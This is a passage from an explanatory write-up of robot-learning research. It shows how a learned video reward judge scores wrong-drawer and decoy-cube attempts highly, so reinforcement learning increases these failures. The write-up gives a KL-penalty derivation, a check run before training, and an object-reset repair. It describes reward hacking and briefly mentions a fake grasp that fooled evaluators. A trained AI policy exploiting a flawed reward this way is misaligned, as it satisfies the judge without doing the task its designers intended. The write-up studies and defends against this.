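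A judge that was much worse at detecting wrong-object failures could still have a respectable overall AUROC. If Robometer had ranked every wrong-object failure above every success, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ would have been zero, but the overall AUROC would still have been about .76. The results from the other starting policy showed a weaker form of this pattern. Over 20,992 attempts by that policy and policies trained from it, the AUROC was .813 against all failures but .372 against wrong-object failures, which means Robometer usually scored attempts on the wrong drawer above successful ones.

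Luo and colleagues rescored saved frames, changing only the instruction, to test whether Robometer used the drawer's name at all.

| Instruction | Average score when the middle drawer opened | Average score for wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | .679 | .619 |
| "open the top drawer" | .747 | .602 |
| "pick up the cup" | .012 | .017 |

The scores collapsed for the cup, so Robometer's scores do depend on the kind of task. But when the instruction asked for the top drawer, the order of the two columns should have reversed, and the gap in favour of the middle drawer widened instead. RoboReward-8B made the same mistake, with average grades of 4.91 for the middle drawer and 4.83 for the top one.

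Subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for the real instruction would not fix the reward. With these numbers, the difference is about −0.07 for successes and +0.02 for wrong-object failures, so the corrected reward would favour the wrong drawer.

The team recommends training judges on examples in which the robot performs the same action on another object. RoboReward's training data already include videos of successful attempts paired with rewritten instructions that the robot did not fulfil, some of which involve a different object. RoboReward-8B still failed here, so the examples may need to contrast neighbouring objects of the same kind, such as two drawers in one cabinet.

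### Which outcomes become more frequent

Wrong-object failures increased even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes on average. A standard result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty explains why.

Let $\pi_0(\tau)$ be the probability that the initial policy produces the attempt $\tau$, and $r(\tau)$ the judge's reward for it. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

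$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The KL divergence is zero if the two policies are the same and grows as they differ. A large $\beta$ keeps the new policy close to the old one, which makes the optimisation weak. Now define a reweighted version of the initial policy,

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing out the KL divergence and substituting this definition gives

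$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}\right] = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The term $\beta\log Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi_\beta$. The best policy can produce the same attempts as the initial one, but each attempt's probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to its exponentiated reward.

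To get the frequency of an outcome $c$, such as opening the wrong drawer, add up the attempts that end in it. If $p_0(c)$ is its initial frequency, the new one is

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta} \mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{r/\beta}]}.$$

Under weak optimisation, $r/\beta$ is small and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. This leaves

$$p_\beta(c) \approx p_0(c)\left[1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[r]}{\beta}\right].$$

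An outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is above the average for all attempts, even if successful attempts score higher.

Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of .61, compared with .32 across all of that policy's attempts. The overall average implies a score of about .18 for the other failures. The table applies the approximation with $\beta = 2$, a value chosen only for illustration.

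| Outcome | Average score | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | .64 | 17.2% | 20.0% |
| Wrong-object failure | .61 | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Other failure | .18 | 68.8% | 63.9% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both grow at the expense of attempts that achieved little, which is the pattern in the experiment.

Under strong optimisation, the attempts with the highest scores matter most. Luo and colleagues saw this in a simpler version of the drawer task, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise inputs to an otherwise frozen policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4. A designer watching the success rate would have noticed that problem, but under weaker optimisation the same fault can go unnoticed because the success rate still rises.

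The formula predicts the direction of change better than its size. To predict the size of the changes in the main experiment, the team reweighted the initial attempts until their average score had risen as much as it did in training. For Robometer, this predicted 9.7 points more success and 7.2 points more wrong-object failures, while the measured increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight runs. For a reward from a small classifier trained on the simulator's outcome labels, it predicted 33.3 points more success, about twice the measured 15.9. These gaps arise partly because reweighting only changes how often existing behaviour occurs, whereas fine-tuning can also create new behaviour.

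### When the wrong object replaces the right one

On the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, but on a stacking task it mainly replaces a successful one.

The robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. In half of the demonstrations the policy learned from, the robot stacked the decoy, and the policy chose a cube mostly by its position. If training makes the policy favour one position, the robot more often stacks whichever cube is there, so the useful comparison is between the average scores of decoy stacks and target stacks.

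When the decoy was almost the same red as the target, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whether that cube was the target or the decoy. Before training, Luo and colleagues predicted the effect of this preference in three set-ups.

| Set-up | Decoy stacks, average score | Target stacks, average score | Prediction | Decoy stacks before and after training |
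|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-red decoy in the favoured position | .67 | .55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target in the favoured position, near-red decoy in the other | .52 | .73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| As in the top row, but with a blue decoy in half of the attempts | about .45 | .67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

The blue decoy changed the prediction because Robometer gave low scores to blue stacks. The policy chose one position for both colours, and the target's position now scored higher on average. In the two set-ups with no predicted increase, Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. Training on the simulator's success signal removed the decoy stacks in all three set-ups.

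So the same judge can train a policy to stack the right cube or the wrong one, depending on where the cubes start. In all three set-ups, decoy stacks scored above the average of all attempts, which was between .30 and .34. Comparing them with this average, as was done for the drawers, would have wrongly predicted an increase in two of the set-ups.

### A check before training

The rule needs only attempts by the initial policy, so a designer can apply it before training starts. The Stanford students also tested their judge in advance, by comparing its scores with the gripper's true distance from the target. Luo and colleagues instead compare the average scores of different outcomes:

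1. Run the initial policy on the test conditions.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the judge.
4. Expect more wrong-object failures if their average score is higher than that of the attempts they compete with.

This took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. The prediction was correct in all nine main studies, and the team made seven of the predictions before training. The team predicted an increase in wrong-object failures in five studies and not in the other four. The scores from the physical robot also fit the rule. Robometer gave the initial policy's wrong-object failures an average score of .59, compared with .10 for all of that policy's trials.

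Nine out of nine is a strong record, but the studies cover only two tasks. Eight of them start from the same two policies, one for drawers and one for stacking, so the nine results are not independent.

The check also requires the designer to know what kind of failure to look for. If nobody had thought of the upper drawer, those attempts would have been counted among the many other failures, which score low on average. The check cannot show an outcome that the initial policy never produces, because reweighting leaves its frequency at zero, but training may still discover that outcome.

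Labelling is easy in a simulator that records where every object is. For a real robot, a person can label a few hundred videos by hand. Hand labelling should work for identifying a drawer, but would be less reliable for a fault hidden from the camera, such as the fake grasp that fooled OpenAI's evaluators.

### Putting the other objects back

If the check predicts a problem, training more gently is not enough. Under Robometer, wrong-object failures rose steadily as the policy moved further from its starting point, so stopping earlier limits these failures but does not prevent them. In six runs from the other starting policy, the classifier trained on outcome labels raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures, but it needed hundreds of labelled attempts from the same task.

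Luo and colleagues propose a repair that needs no outcome labels. In a wrong-object failure, the robot gets its score by moving an object that the instruction does not name, so they remove that movement from the pictures. After an attempt, the program restores the simulator's saved state for each of the eight frames. It puts every unnamed object back where it started, leaves the robot and the named objects where they were in that frame, and renders the frame again. Robometer then scores the new frames with the original instruction.

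On the initial drawer attempts, this cut the average score of wrong-object failures from .61 to .19, while the average for successes barely changed, from .64 to .61. Wrong-object failures now scored below the average of .27 for all attempts, so the check predicted that they would not increase. The team then trained new policies on this reward and on two control variants.

| Reward | Drawer: success | Drawer: wrong object | Stacking: success | Stacking: wrong object |
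|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 17% | 14% | 19% | 20% |
| Other objects put back | 31–32% | 14–18% | 80–83% | 0% |
| Rendered again, nothing moved | 28% | 26% | 1–23% | 37–71% |
| No reward if another object moved | 5% | 6% | not reported | not reported |

The ranges cover three training runs. The stacking columns use the set-up in which Robometer had increased decoy stacks. Rendering the frames again without moving anything did not fix the problem, so the improvement came from putting the objects back.

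Withholding the reward whenever another object moved more than 1 mm was too strict. In 85 of the initial policy's 88 successful drawer attempts, the robot had nudged another drawer at least that far, so almost every success went unrewarded.

The repair also worked on the physical robot. Policies trained in simulation with the repaired reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for policies trained on ordinary Robometer scores. Success rates were about the same, at 18.3% and 17.5%.

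The repair needs no outcome labels, but someone still has to tell the program which object the instruction names, a distinction Robometer failed to make. In both tasks, the simulator could also measure success directly, and on the drawers that measure worked as well as the repaired reward. The repair would be more valuable for a kind of task the paper does not test, such as folding one particular cloth, where it is easy to identify the object but hard to write a formula for success.

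Putting objects back also hides side effects. If a robot knocks over a glass while opening the correct drawer, the new pictures show the glass still standing. In the drawer experiment, the share of attempts in which the robot pulled out the upper drawer rose by 4.7 percentage points with the repaired reward and by 5.0 with the simulator's measure. The repair did no extra harm there, but neither reward discourages such side effects.

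The method also depends on a simulator that can save a state, change it and render it again. The trials showed that a policy trained this way can run on a real robot, but a system that trains directly on real camera footage would need another way to produce the altered pictures.

### Whether another camera would help

Luo and colleagues tested only one reward camera, so the effect of adding another view can only be inferred.

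Another view can remove only one of the three sources of error, missing information, and that does not explain the drawer results. Editing the pictures to put the upper drawer back lowered Robometer's score from .61 to .19, so the original frames must have shown that drawer moving, and the movement must have affected the score. Robometer also kept giving the middle drawer higher scores when the instruction named the top one. It therefore seems to fail at matching the instruction to the right drawer, and a second camera would mostly show the same open drawer from another side.

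Even a very informative second camera might not be enough if the program averaged the scores. Suppose that Robometer gave every wrong-object failure a score of 0 from the new camera and scored everything else as before. The average for wrong-object failures would fall from .61 to about .31, and the average over all attempts from .32 to about .28. Wrong-object failures would still be slightly above average, so the rule would still predict an increase. Taking the minimum of the two scores would solve the problem here, but only because the example assumes that the new camera lets Robometer tell the drawers apart.

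Another camera is more likely to help with stacking. Robometer gave decoy stacks average scores of .52 to .67 when the decoy was nearly red, but only .12 to .17 when it was blue. It evidently used the cube's colour when the difference was obvious, so a closer or better-lit view might help with the near-red decoy. Its bias towards one starting position might also depend on the camera, and averaging over several views could then reduce it.

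A researcher could test these possibilities without any new training by rendering the initial policy's saved attempts from other cameras, scoring them again and comparing the averages for each outcome.
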